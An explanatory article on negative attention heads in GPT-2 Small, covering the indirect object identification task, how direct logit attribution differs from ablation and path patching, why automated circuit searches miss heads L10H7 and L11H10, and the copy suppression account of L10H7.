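# Negative attention heads and copy suppression in language models

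## Attention heads, logits, and direct and total effects

A negative attention head is a component of a language model whose main direct effect is to make particular next words less likely. These words usually appear in the input text already, and occasionally one of them is the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explained most of what one such head does. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that occurs in the text, the head attends back to that word, and its output lowers the word's score. Other researchers had found negative heads before this explanation existed, by measuring how much each head adds directly to the score of the right answer. For a few heads, that contribution was large and negative.

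How much we can conclude from such a number depends on how it was measured, and especially on the difference between a head's direct effect, which is what it writes towards the output, and its total effect, which is how the output changes when the head is removed.

### The model and the task

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. Like later language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and gives every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all, and about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Researchers chose it because it is small enough to examine completely.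 They can remove each head in turn on thousands of sentences and multiply out a head's weights against the whole vocabulary. Heads are named by layer and number, counting from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10.

The best-known test is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". Mary, the name that occurs once, is the indirect object (IO), and John, the repeated name, is the subject (S). They made the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model scored IO above S 99.3% of the time and gave IO an average probability of 49%.

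"Interpretability in the Wild" traced GPT-2 small's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that John occurs twice, and others carry that information to the end of the prompt. There, the name mover heads attend mostly to Mary and raise Mary's logit. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the names but lower Mary's logit.

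The task is hand-picked, which limits what it can show about language models in general. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, accepts this criticism as fairly legitimate and lists what made the task so tractable: templates can generate as much data as needed, there are two obvious candidates to compare, and changing one name in the second clause reverses the right answer. Ordinary text has none of these features.

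### What a head writes

A transformer maintains a vector at each token position, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. The vector starts as an embedding of the token and its position. Every attention head then adds a vector to it, and so does every MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Components can only add to it, so a later component can cancel an earlier one only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. The paper reports hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, and suggests that they might be clearing space for other information.

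Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head's output at position i is

h(i) = Σ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j), summed over positions j,

where x(j) is the residual stream at position j (normalised, on entry to the head), A(i, j) is the attention that position i pays to position j, and W_OV is a fixed matrix of weights. Two circuits meet in this formula. The QK circuit, named after the query and key weights, compares the residual streams at the two positions and so decides the attention. The OV circuit, named after the output and value weights, decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

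Attention weights are never negative and sum to one for each position, so the OV circuit alone determines whether attending to "Mary" raises or lowers the logit of "Mary". In an ordinary copying head, the OV circuit maps a token to a vector that raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying heads of this sort. A head whose OV circuit has the opposite sign can have a sensible attention pattern and still lower the logits of the tokens it attends to.

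Both circuits take the residual stream as input, so earlier heads can change where a later head attends and what it moves. In the IOI circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers' attention away from John. These heads strongly affect the answer, but mostly through other heads.

### Reading off the direct effect

Every token t has an unembedding vector u(t), the direction in the residual stream that raises its logit. The model normalises the final residual stream by centring it and dividing by its standard deviation σ, and then takes the dot product with u(t). (A learned rescaling and shift come in between, and analysts usually fold them into the unembedding.) Because the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Direct logit attribution computes the term that belongs to a head with output h:

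direct logit attribution = (h / σ) · v

Here v is u(t) for a single token, or u(IO) − u(S) when comparing the two names. Analysts hold σ fixed at its value from the ordinary run because it depends on all the components together, and the terms would otherwise not add up to the total.

The logit difference compares two names by subtracting the logit of a chosen wrong answer from that of the right one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and this constant cancels in the difference but not in a single logit. Other effects that are equal for both names also cancel, such as how strongly the sentence calls for a name rather than "the" or "them". GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, and a difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. However, a head can contribute −1 either by lowering the logit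 of the right answer, Mary, or by raising that of the wrong one, John. Showing that a head suppresses the right answer therefore requires looking at the two logits separately.

The logit lens applies the same unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, which shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for an interpretability library, runs both methods on eight IOI prompts. The logit lens shows that the model cannot do the task at all until layer 7. Nearly all of its success comes from the attention heads of layer 9, and the logit difference falls after that. Attribution to single heads explains this rise and fall, because L9H6 and L9H9 contribute strongly to the right answer, while L10H7 and L11H10 contribute strongly against it.

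Because attribution holds the scale fixed, it only approximates a head's direct effect, and for single logits the approximation is not always close. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) computed each head's exact direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream and normalising again. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, attribution differed from the exact value by 49% of the average effect size. The error was zero in a version of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation.

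This is less of a problem for the IOI results, because a change in σ scales all the logits together. On one prompt in the TransformerLens notebook, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" has 15.35. A 2% change in scale would move the "Mary" logit by about 0.36 but the gap between the two by less than 0.1. Attribution to a logit difference should therefore be much safer than attribution to one large logit, at least when the two candidates have similarly high logits.

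### Removing a head

Unlike attribution, ablation changes the model's computation. The investigator replaces a head's output, recomputes everything downstream, and compares the new logits with the old ones. The difference measures the head's total effect, which includes its effects through later components.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with the head's average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name belongs in a certain place but not which name it was. The average can still be a value the model never produces. Nanda gives the example of outputs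 that always lie on a circle, whose mean is the centre.

Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses this method. The replacement is a vector the head really produces, but it may carry some signal from the other text.

The choice of ablation method affects the size of the measured effect. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put ablations on a single scale, where +1 is a component's normal signal, 0 is no signal favouring either answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary with the prompt, and the experimenter does not control them. Two studies that "remove" the same head may therefore have removed different amounts of its contribution.

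Wang and colleagues devised path patching, a more selective method that follows a head's influence along chosen routes. To isolate the route from a head to the output, they run the model on an IOI sentence and on its counterpart with three unrelated names, and store every head's output. They then run the IOI sentence again, replacing one head's output with its output from the counterpart and freezing all the other heads at their original outputs. They measure the head's direct effect as the change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs. A fall means that the head had been supporting the right name, and a rise means that it had been opposing it.

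Path patching is similar but not identical to direct logit attribution. Wang and colleagues froze the other heads but let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute. In GPT-2 Small, the MLPs in layers 10 and 11 come after L10H7. If the head's output changes what they write, path patching counts that change as part of the head's direct effect, but attribution does not. The baselines also differ, because attribution counts everything the head wrote, whereas path patching counts only what changes when the names change.

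In practice, the two methods seem to broadly agree. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), which studied how the same model handles numbers, compared the logit lens with direct effects from path patching and found the same pattern with different magnitudes. This agreement is stronger evidence for which components matter, and in which direction, than for any exact figure.

### Why the measurements disagree

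Attribution and ablation can give different values for a head's effect, as in this invented example with two heads. Head A adds +2.0 to the logit of the right answer. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's output and adds −1.4 to the same logit. If A writes nothing, B writes nothing either.

| Run | A adds | B adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | +2.0 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| A removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
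| B removed | +2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| A removed, B frozen at its old output | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The attributions of heads A and B are +2.0 and −1.4. Removing A lowers the logit by only 0.6, because B's negative contribution disappears too. Removing B raises the logit by 1.4, which matches its attribution because this example has no components after B whose output could change.

Both figures for A are correct. A writes +2.0 towards the answer, and removing it leaves the model only 0.6 worse off. The last row of the table reconciles them. With B frozen, removing A takes the sum from +0.6 to −1.4, a loss of 2.0. An investigator who relied on removal alone would rank A as less important than B, even though B has an effect only after A has acted. Relying on attribution alone would lead them to expect a loss of 2.0 from removing A, more than three times the actual loss.

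Unlike total effects, direct effects also add up. The two heads' attributions sum to +0.6, which is their combined contribution. Ablating A alone leaves the model 0.6 worse off, and ablating the other head alone leaves it 1.4 better off. Adding these results would suggest that ablating both heads leaves the model 0.8 better off, but it would leave the model 0.6 worse off, the same as ablating A alone.

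A wrote 2.0, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda call this gap self-repair. In the example, the gap arises because B was already subtracting 1.4 and stops when A is removed, not because B starts to compensate, as the name might suggest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the self-repair in real models works this way, with later components already opposing a signal before anyone interferes with it.

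The difference between a component's direct and total effects depends a lot on its depth in the model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed whole layers from a larger model and found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct. The negative heads in GPT-2 Small are near the end of the model, where the two measures should be fairly close. L11H10 is in the last layer, so no other head can respond to it, and only the final MLP and the normalisation come between its output and the logits. L10H7 is followed by one more layer of heads, which includes L11H10.

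## The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the output, so they first found the heads that write directly to the logits. They used path patching to measure every head's direct effect at the last word of the sentence, the "to" before the missing name.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these three the name mover heads. They called L10H7 and L11H10 the negative name mover heads because patching either one raised the logit difference, which means that its direct contribution lowers Mary's logit relative to John's.

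Direct logit attribution in the TransformerLens notebook identifies the same two heads. The notebook uses eight prompts, in pairs that differ only in which of the two names appears twice. This pairing cancels out GPT-2 Small's bias towards some names regardless of the sentence. For example, a bias in its final normalisation favours "John" over "Mary" by 1 logit. On these prompts, L10H7 contributed about −1.9 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names, which made the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. This contribution is more than half the size of the model's final logit difference of 3.55.

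The two methods agree less on the heads with positive effects. In the notebook, L9H6 and L9H9 stand out and the other name movers are among the weaker contributors, whereas L10H0 also had a large effect in path patching.

### What the heads write

To see what these heads do to each name, Wang and colleagues looked at the two names separately. On 500 sentences, they compared the attention a head paid to a name with the dot product of the head's output and that name's unembedding vector. For the name movers, more attention to a name went with a larger push towards it, with a correlation above 0.81. L10H7 and L11H10 wrote in the opposite direction, away from whichever name they attended to. (The dot products leave out the final normalisation, so they show the direction and relative size of the push but are not in logits.)

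This comparison still mixes two things, because the sentence affects both where a head attends and what it finds there. To test the OV circuit separately, Wang and colleagues devised a copy score:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to turn the result into logits.
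4. Check whether the original name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative copy score repeats the test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so a sample passes if reversing the head's output would strongly promote the name. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

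Starting after the first MLP, rather than at the token embedding, makes sense because the first MLP in GPT-2 Small matters a great deal on almost any task. Nanda's best guess in the TransformerLens notebook is that it extends the embedding, and that later layers get the identity of the token at a position mostly from its output.

The copy scores show that the two heads have an OV circuit for lowering names in general, and that nothing about this particular sentence is needed to produce the negative sign. They don't show when the heads attend to a name, or whether they do the same to other words. (They do, as later work on copy suppression found.)

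### Which name the heads attend to

On IOI sentences, L10H7 and L11H10 attend mainly to the indirect object (IO), Mary, and so lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues reported that these heads share the name movers' properties, except that they write with the opposite sign. The name movers' attention to the IO averages 0.59. Attention patterns in the TransformerLens notebook also show both kinds of head attending from the last word to the IO.

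A patching experiment in the same notebook supports this. It pairs sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with a version in which Mary gives the bag, so the correct answer is John. While the model processes the second version, the experimenter replaces one part of a head's computation with the same part computed on the original sentence. Replacing the attention patterns of L10H7 and L11H10 had a large effect, while replacing their value vectors, which contain the information a head can read from each position, had almost no effect.

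The first clause is identical in both sentences, so a head reading the two names there has the same value vectors available in each case, and only which name it attends to can change. The result also makes it unlikely that these heads read much from the second mention of the subject, where the sentences differ and new value vectors should have mattered.

Some later descriptions get this wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which Claude Opus 4.1 runs experiments on a circuit's components and proposes what each one does, and GPT-5 judges which published description each proposal matches. To check whether the models already knew the published results, the researchers asked them to describe the IOI circuit without running experiments. GPT-5 called L10H7 a "subject suppressor" that attends to the subject's name and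 lowers its logit.

This cannot be right, because a head that lowered John's logit would increase the logit difference, and patching it would make the model worse at this task. Both path patching and direct logit attribution found the opposite for L10H7. Haklay and colleagues presented the answer as a sign of memorisation and did not discuss the mistake, although their table of the circuit has the correct description. Their paper also lists a head that does lower the subject's logit, but it is in another model, Pythia-160M, where it improves performance.

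### The difference from S-inhibition heads

GPT-5's mistake is easier to understand because another group of heads in the IOI circuit has a similar-sounding function. The S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) also stop the model from answering "John", but they do this by changing where the name movers attend. GPT-5's answer incorrectly described heads of this type, too, as lowering the subject's logit directly.

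The S-inhibition heads attend from the last word of the sentence mostly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. Their output at that word becomes part of the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from all four heads to these queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which reduced the logit difference.

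Wang and colleagues then asked whether this signal encoded the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. They altered sentences so that one kind of information was wrong or missing, then patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these sentences into the original run.

| Information about the name | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
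| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are average logit differences. Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model prefer John, while reversing the name alone roughly halved its preference for Mary. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 if the information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random.

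Most of the S-inhibition heads' effect therefore comes from a signal about where the first "John" is. This signal doesn't specify which name is at that position, so it can lower John's logit only through a later head that attends to the names. L10H7 and L11H10 lower a name's logit directly by writing against its unembedding vector.

The same signals probably steer the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues traced the path only to the ordinary name movers, but in the TransformerLens experiment, L10H7 and L11H10 also depended on an attention pattern that changes with the answer. If so, the S-inhibition heads help the model by guiding the name movers to Mary, but also hurt it by guiding the negative heads there.

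### Removing the heads inside the circuit

Path patching measured what the negative heads write towards the output. To measure their total effect, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated them after ablating every attention head outside the circuit. The results are in an appendix, as part of a test of whether each head in the circuit is necessary.

| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference | Change |
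|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 | |
| L11H10 | 3.13 | +0.51 |
| L10H7 | 3.27 | +0.65 |
| Both | 4.07 | +1.45 |

Removing either head makes the circuit better at the task, and removing both raises its logit difference above the complete model's 3.56. Removing the name mover L9H9 from the intact circuit lowers the logit difference by only 0.36, although other heads make up for part of the loss.

The starting value of 2.62 is questionable. The main text of the paper's November 2022 version reports that the circuit's score differs from the full model's by 0.46, or 87% of the full model's performance, which implies a score of about 3.10. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. This comparison uses 2.62 because it comes from the same appendix table as the other three values. With 3.10 as the baseline, removing L11H10 would add only 0.03 and removing L10H7 would add 0.17, so the single-head effects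 are uncertain.

Two other comparisons avoid the problem because neither uses the intact circuit. Removing L10H7 adds 0.94 to the logit difference if L11H10 is already gone, and removing L11H10 adds 0.80 if L10H7 is already gone. Each head clearly has a substantial negative effect, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the full model's logit difference.

The two heads also seem to interact. L11H10 takes away 0.80 when L10H7 is absent, but only 0.51 when it is present (or 0.03 on the other baseline). L10H7 comes first, so a natural explanation is that it does some of the suppressing and leaves less for L11H10 to do. The final MLP and the normalisation could also explain part of the difference.

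Wang and colleagues included these heads, even though the circuit improves without them, because they wanted a circuit that behaves like the model, including where the model suppresses its own answer. Their first criterion, faithfulness, compares the average logit differences of the circuit and the model. It turned out to be a weak test of whether the negative heads belong. A simpler circuit without negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, while the circuit that included them was off by 0.46. Presumably, the errors from leaving out heads that help and heads that hurt offset each other.

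A second criterion, completeness, compares the circuit and the model again after removing the same heads from both. The simpler circuit did worse here. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model often kept much more of its performance than the simpler circuit did. This is probably due in large part to the missing backup heads, so it is only indirect evidence for including the negative heads.

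The larger circuit also failed when an automatic search looked for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. The gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Of the four sets the paper lists, three include L10H7 and two of these also include L11H10. The sets mix heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing from the circuit.

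### The hedging hypothesis

It is strange for training to produce heads that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads might help the model "hedge" and avoid a very high loss when it makes a mistake. They presented this as speculation and did not test it.

The idea depends on how training penalises errors. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two words are possible and the model gives its favourite either 99% or 90%:

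| Probability of the favourite | Loss if it is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Lowering the probability of the model's top prediction from 99% to 90% raises the loss by about 0.1 when that prediction is right and reduces it by 2.3 when it is wrong. This lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time. A head that lowers the logit of the model's current top prediction could therefore reduce the average loss, even though it usually acts against the right answer.

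Hedging between Mary and John would help little on the IOI task, where GPT-2 Small almost always prefers the right name. But the model didn't train on IOI sentences. If copying a name from earlier in the text is a less reliable guess in ordinary writing, the heads could be useful there and behave the same way on this task. Later experiments examined whether the heads improve the model's calibration.

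### Why automated searches can miss negative heads

Wang and colleagues found the negative heads because they looked at large effects in both directions. Automated circuit search methods don't always do this.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one component to another. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 such edges. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the signal on one edge at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If this worsens a chosen measure by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently deletes the edge, and otherwise it keeps it.

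When ACDC measures performance by the logit difference, cutting the edge from L10H7 to the output raises the score, so ACDC deletes the edge at any positive threshold. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover the negative heads at any threshold with this measure. Such a search can also produce a circuit that scores higher than the full model, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did after they removed both heads.

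ACDC's standard measure is instead the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the circuit's probabilities with the model's over the whole vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t)), summed over all tokens t,

where p is the model's probability and q is the circuit's. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Making "Mary" too likely therefore counts as an error, just as making it too unlikely does. This gives ACDC a reason to keep the negative heads, but in practice it recovered them only at a low threshold, which also let in many additional heads.

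Measuring probability can miss negative heads for a different reason. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran the model on a corrupted sentence and replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average across heads, in either direction. In one version, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes John the right answer. The logit difference detected both negative heads, but the probability of the original answer missed L11H10.

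In the corrupted sentences, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The cutoff for detection was a fall of 0.027. L11H10 lowered the probability by 0.022, which was close to the largest possible effect but too small to meet the cutoff.

Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation by replacing all the names with unrelated ones. The probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both negative heads. The logit difference still detected them, since logits have no lower limit. When Zhang and Nanda instead added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", the original answer kept a probability of 0.13, and both measures detected both heads.

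However, the noise misleadingly made L0H10, an early head that helps detect the repeated name, appear to hurt performance. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under the noise, probably because such an early head reads the noisy embedding directly. A head that helps on normal text can therefore appear harmful because of how an experimenter damages the input.

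Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference as a measure, even though ACDC missed the negative heads when using it. These results are compatible because Zhang and Nanda looked for unusually large effects of either sign, whereas ACDC kept only edges whose removal lowered the score. The logit difference can reveal a negative head, but a search that treats every improvement in the score as harmless will miss it.

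Another option is to avoid measuring performance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input into a few active features, on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's attention heads. They used five ordinary IOI sentences and five in which a third person did the giving, so neither of the first two names was clearly right.

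For each head and sentence, O'Neill and Bui kept only the index of the most active feature. They counted a head as part of the circuit if many of its features appeared only in the IOI sentences. This method recovered the negative name movers, which makes sense because it tests whether a head behaves differently on the task, not whether it helps. The selection score alone therefore cannot identify a head as negative. O'Neill and Bui also describe these heads as calibrating the model's probabilities as if this were established, but Wang and colleagues only speculated that they do.

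Other methods also find the two heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses a method that first calculates how relevant each head is to the output, then how relevant earlier heads are to those already found. On 25 IOI sentences, the first step found L10H7 and L11H10, as well as all three name movers and some of the backup heads.

A search method's measured success also depends on the list of heads used to grade it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, compares the heads that six algorithms find on the IOI task with a standard list of six classes. The list includes the name movers, their backups and the S-inhibition heads, but not the negative name movers, so an algorithm would get no credit for ranking L10H7 and L11H10 highly.

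## How head L10H7 suppresses words copied from the context

The IOI experiments show what L10H7 does in one kind of sentence, where it lowers the logit of a name. McDougall and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary text, in work that first appeared as a preprint in October 2023. They concluded that names are one case of a more general behaviour, copy suppression, which by their estimate accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. They define it in three steps, with the phrase "All's fair in love and" as their example:

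1. Prior copying: components in earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the context. At the word "and", they predict that "love" comes next.
2. Attention: L10H7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love".
3. Suppression: the head writes against the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers that word's logit.

The correct next word after "All's fair in love and" is "war". In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the study, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that ablating L10H7 makes GPT-2 Small wrongly predict "love" again.

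The head can make "war" more likely without raising its logit, by lowering the logit of "love". As an invented example, suppose that without the head the model would give "love" 40%, "war" 30% and all other words 30%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1 and changes nothing else, "love" falls to about 20%. The probabilities must sum to one, so "war" rises to about 40%.

These steps are the same whether or not the early prediction is right. The definition also covers cases where the earlier components didn't copy the word. They might predict "love" for some other reason, and the head would still suppress it as long as the word is in the context.

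### Behaviour on ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues tested the head on OpenWebText, an open-source replication of GPT-2's training data. They mean-ablated L10H7's effect on the output and looked for tokens where this increased the model's loss, meaning that the head had improved the prediction. The 5% of completions where the head had the largest effect accounted for half of its total reduction in loss, so the researchers sampled from these.

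They then turned the three steps into conditions that they could check for each completion:

1. The logit lens, applied just before L10H7, has a token from the context among its ten most likely predictions.
2. That token is one of the two that L10H7 attends to most.
3. It is also among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowers most.

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three criteria. One is about millions of Adobe users picking "easy-to-guess" passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the head suppresses the prediction "Adobe", and the actual next word is "passwords". Another mentions a tourist area in Beijing and continues "A university in". Here the head suppresses "Beijing", and the actual next word is "Northeastern". In both cases the copied word is a sensible guess, since the text is clearly about Adobe or Beijing, but it is wrong at that point.

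The first condition is easy to meet, because words like "the" often appear both in the context and among the likely predictions. The third is much stricter. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the same token has to be one of the ten that the head lowers most and one of the two it attends to most. It would be surprising for 80% of cases to meet all three conditions by chance.

However, the sample contains only cases where the head helped a lot, so it shows how the head helps but not what it does on a typical word. Across OpenWebText, McDougall and colleagues found almost as many completions where L10H7 worsened the prediction as where it improved it. The average benefit is also small. Removing the head's direct effect on the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03.

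Removing only the head's indirect effects, through later components, raised the loss by 0.0016, so most of its usefulness comes from what it writes directly to the output. The next part of the study relies on this, because it infers the head's behaviour from its weights and ignores everything between the head and the logits.

### What the head writes for each token

Text samples can only cover the words that happen to occur in them. To cover the whole vocabulary, the researchers worked out what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token s and the residual stream at that position contained information about s alone. For any token t, the effect on its logit is

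OV(t, s) = u(t) · W_OV e(s),

where u(t) is the unembedding vector of t and e(s) is a vector that represents s. Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives a matrix with about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns. The column for "love" contains the change to every logit when the head attends to "love", and the diagonal entry in that column is the change to the logit of "love" itself.

A negative diagonal entry means the head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. A head that lowered every logit by the same amount would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a negative entry isn't quite enough to show suppression. McDougall and colleagues therefore ranked each diagonal entry against the rest of its column. The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative for 84.70% of tokens and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. If the ranking were random, it would be among the ten most negative for only about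 one token in 5,000.

The ranks also don't depend on the final normalisation or on how strongly the head attends to a token. The normalisation divides all the logits by the same number, and weaker attention to a token shrinks everything the head writes about it in proportion, so the order within a column stays the same.

Wang and colleagues' negative copy score measured almost the same thing for names, using residual streams from IOI sentences. The new matrix is computed without sentences and covers words such as "Adobe", "cocaine" and "passwords" as well as names such as "Mary".

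### Why the first MLP stands in for the embedding

McDougall and colleagues computed e(s) by passing the token's embedding, the vector that enters the model at the first layer, through the first MLP. They switched off the first layer's attention so that no other token could influence the result. They call the output the token's effective embedding.

GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for its embeddings and unembeddings (tied embeddings), so a token's raw embedding points in much the same direction as the vector that predicts that token. If the raw embedding stayed unchanged in the residual stream, it would push the model to repeat the current token. Later layers need to distinguish the token at a position from the token that should come next, and the first MLP may make this possible by giving each token a second, different vector.

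An experiment supports this choice. The researchers ran GPT-2 Small on 3,000 documents and subtracted the raw token embeddings from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, whereas it should have risen substantially if later layers relied on the raw embeddings to identify words. The later layers evidently get their information about each token from elsewhere, probably from the first MLP's output.

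### Checks on real text

In a real sentence, the residual stream at a word also carries information about the surrounding words, so the head might write something different from what the matrix predicts. To check this, McDougall and colleagues took every pair of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where more than 10% of L10H7's attention from one position went to the other. They used direct logit attribution to measure how the information the head moved between the two positions affected the logits. In 78.24% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits were lowered most.

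This is close to the 84.70% from the weights, even though the matrix calculation counts each token in the vocabulary once, however rare it is, and the text sample counts a token each time the head attends to it. The agreement is good evidence that the idealised calculation describes what the head actually writes.

In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention outputs of each layer. In layer 10, they found features that strongly lower the logit of a word already in the context, including one for "paper". Earlier occurrences of the word activate these features, and L10H7 contributes more to them than any other head does.

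This confirmation is limited because Kissane and colleagues looked only briefly at 30 features per layer, and they acknowledge that knowing the earlier results made familiar kinds of feature easier to spot. Two of the researchers, Conmy and Nanda, had also worked on the copy suppression study. But the autoencoder was trained without any information about which head was supposed to suppress words.

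In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used this kind of matrix to develop a general method for identifying what heads do. They describe a function as a list of token pairs, such as each country and its capital, and count how often a head's weights map the first token strongly to the second. Reversing the signs shows whether the head suppresses the second token instead. Their method correctly identified the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 Small and found 25 more heads with similar functions.

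It also found additional functions in every head that earlier studies had described, so L10H7's weights may do more than suppress copies. These extra functions could be minor, because the method counts a head as having a function if as few as 15% of the pairs pass. It also analyzes only the OV circuit, which can't show whether the head ever attends to the relevant tokens.

### Words that escape

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "the", "in" and "to". McDougall and colleagues also took a random sample of the 3,724 tokens that they counted as not suppressed. It included "plainly", "utterly", "obtaining" and "Before", but few nouns. (These 3,724 tokens are 7.41% of the vocabulary, about half of the 15.3% that miss the ten most negative entries, so the researchers must have used a looser cutoff here.)

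The exceptions, function words such as "of", make sense for a head that corrects copying. Once "Beijing" appears in a text, it is much more likely to appear again, but seeing "of" barely changes the chance of seeing it again, because nearly every text contains it. Copying function words in earlier layers would therefore do little to improve predictions, so L10H7 has no such copying to correct. Function words also tend to have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 Small. The exceptions fit several theories of why such heads form in training.

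### How a prediction directs attention

The OV circuit explains what happens once L10H7 attends to "love", but not why it attends there. According to the definition of copy suppression, the prediction of "love" at the word "and" causes the head to attend to the earlier "love".

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it could attend to. To test the claim, McDougall and colleagues again used an idealised case. At the current position, they replaced the residual stream with the unembedding vector of one token t, as if the model were predicting t and nothing else. At the source position, they used the effective embedding of one token s. The attention score is then

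QK(t, s) = u(t) · W_QK e(s),

where W_QK contains the head's query and key weights. This gives another matrix with a row and a column for every token. The row for "love" shows how strongly a prediction of "love" would draw the head to each token in the vocabulary. If the head carries out copy suppression, the highest score in this row should be on the diagonal, at "love" itself.

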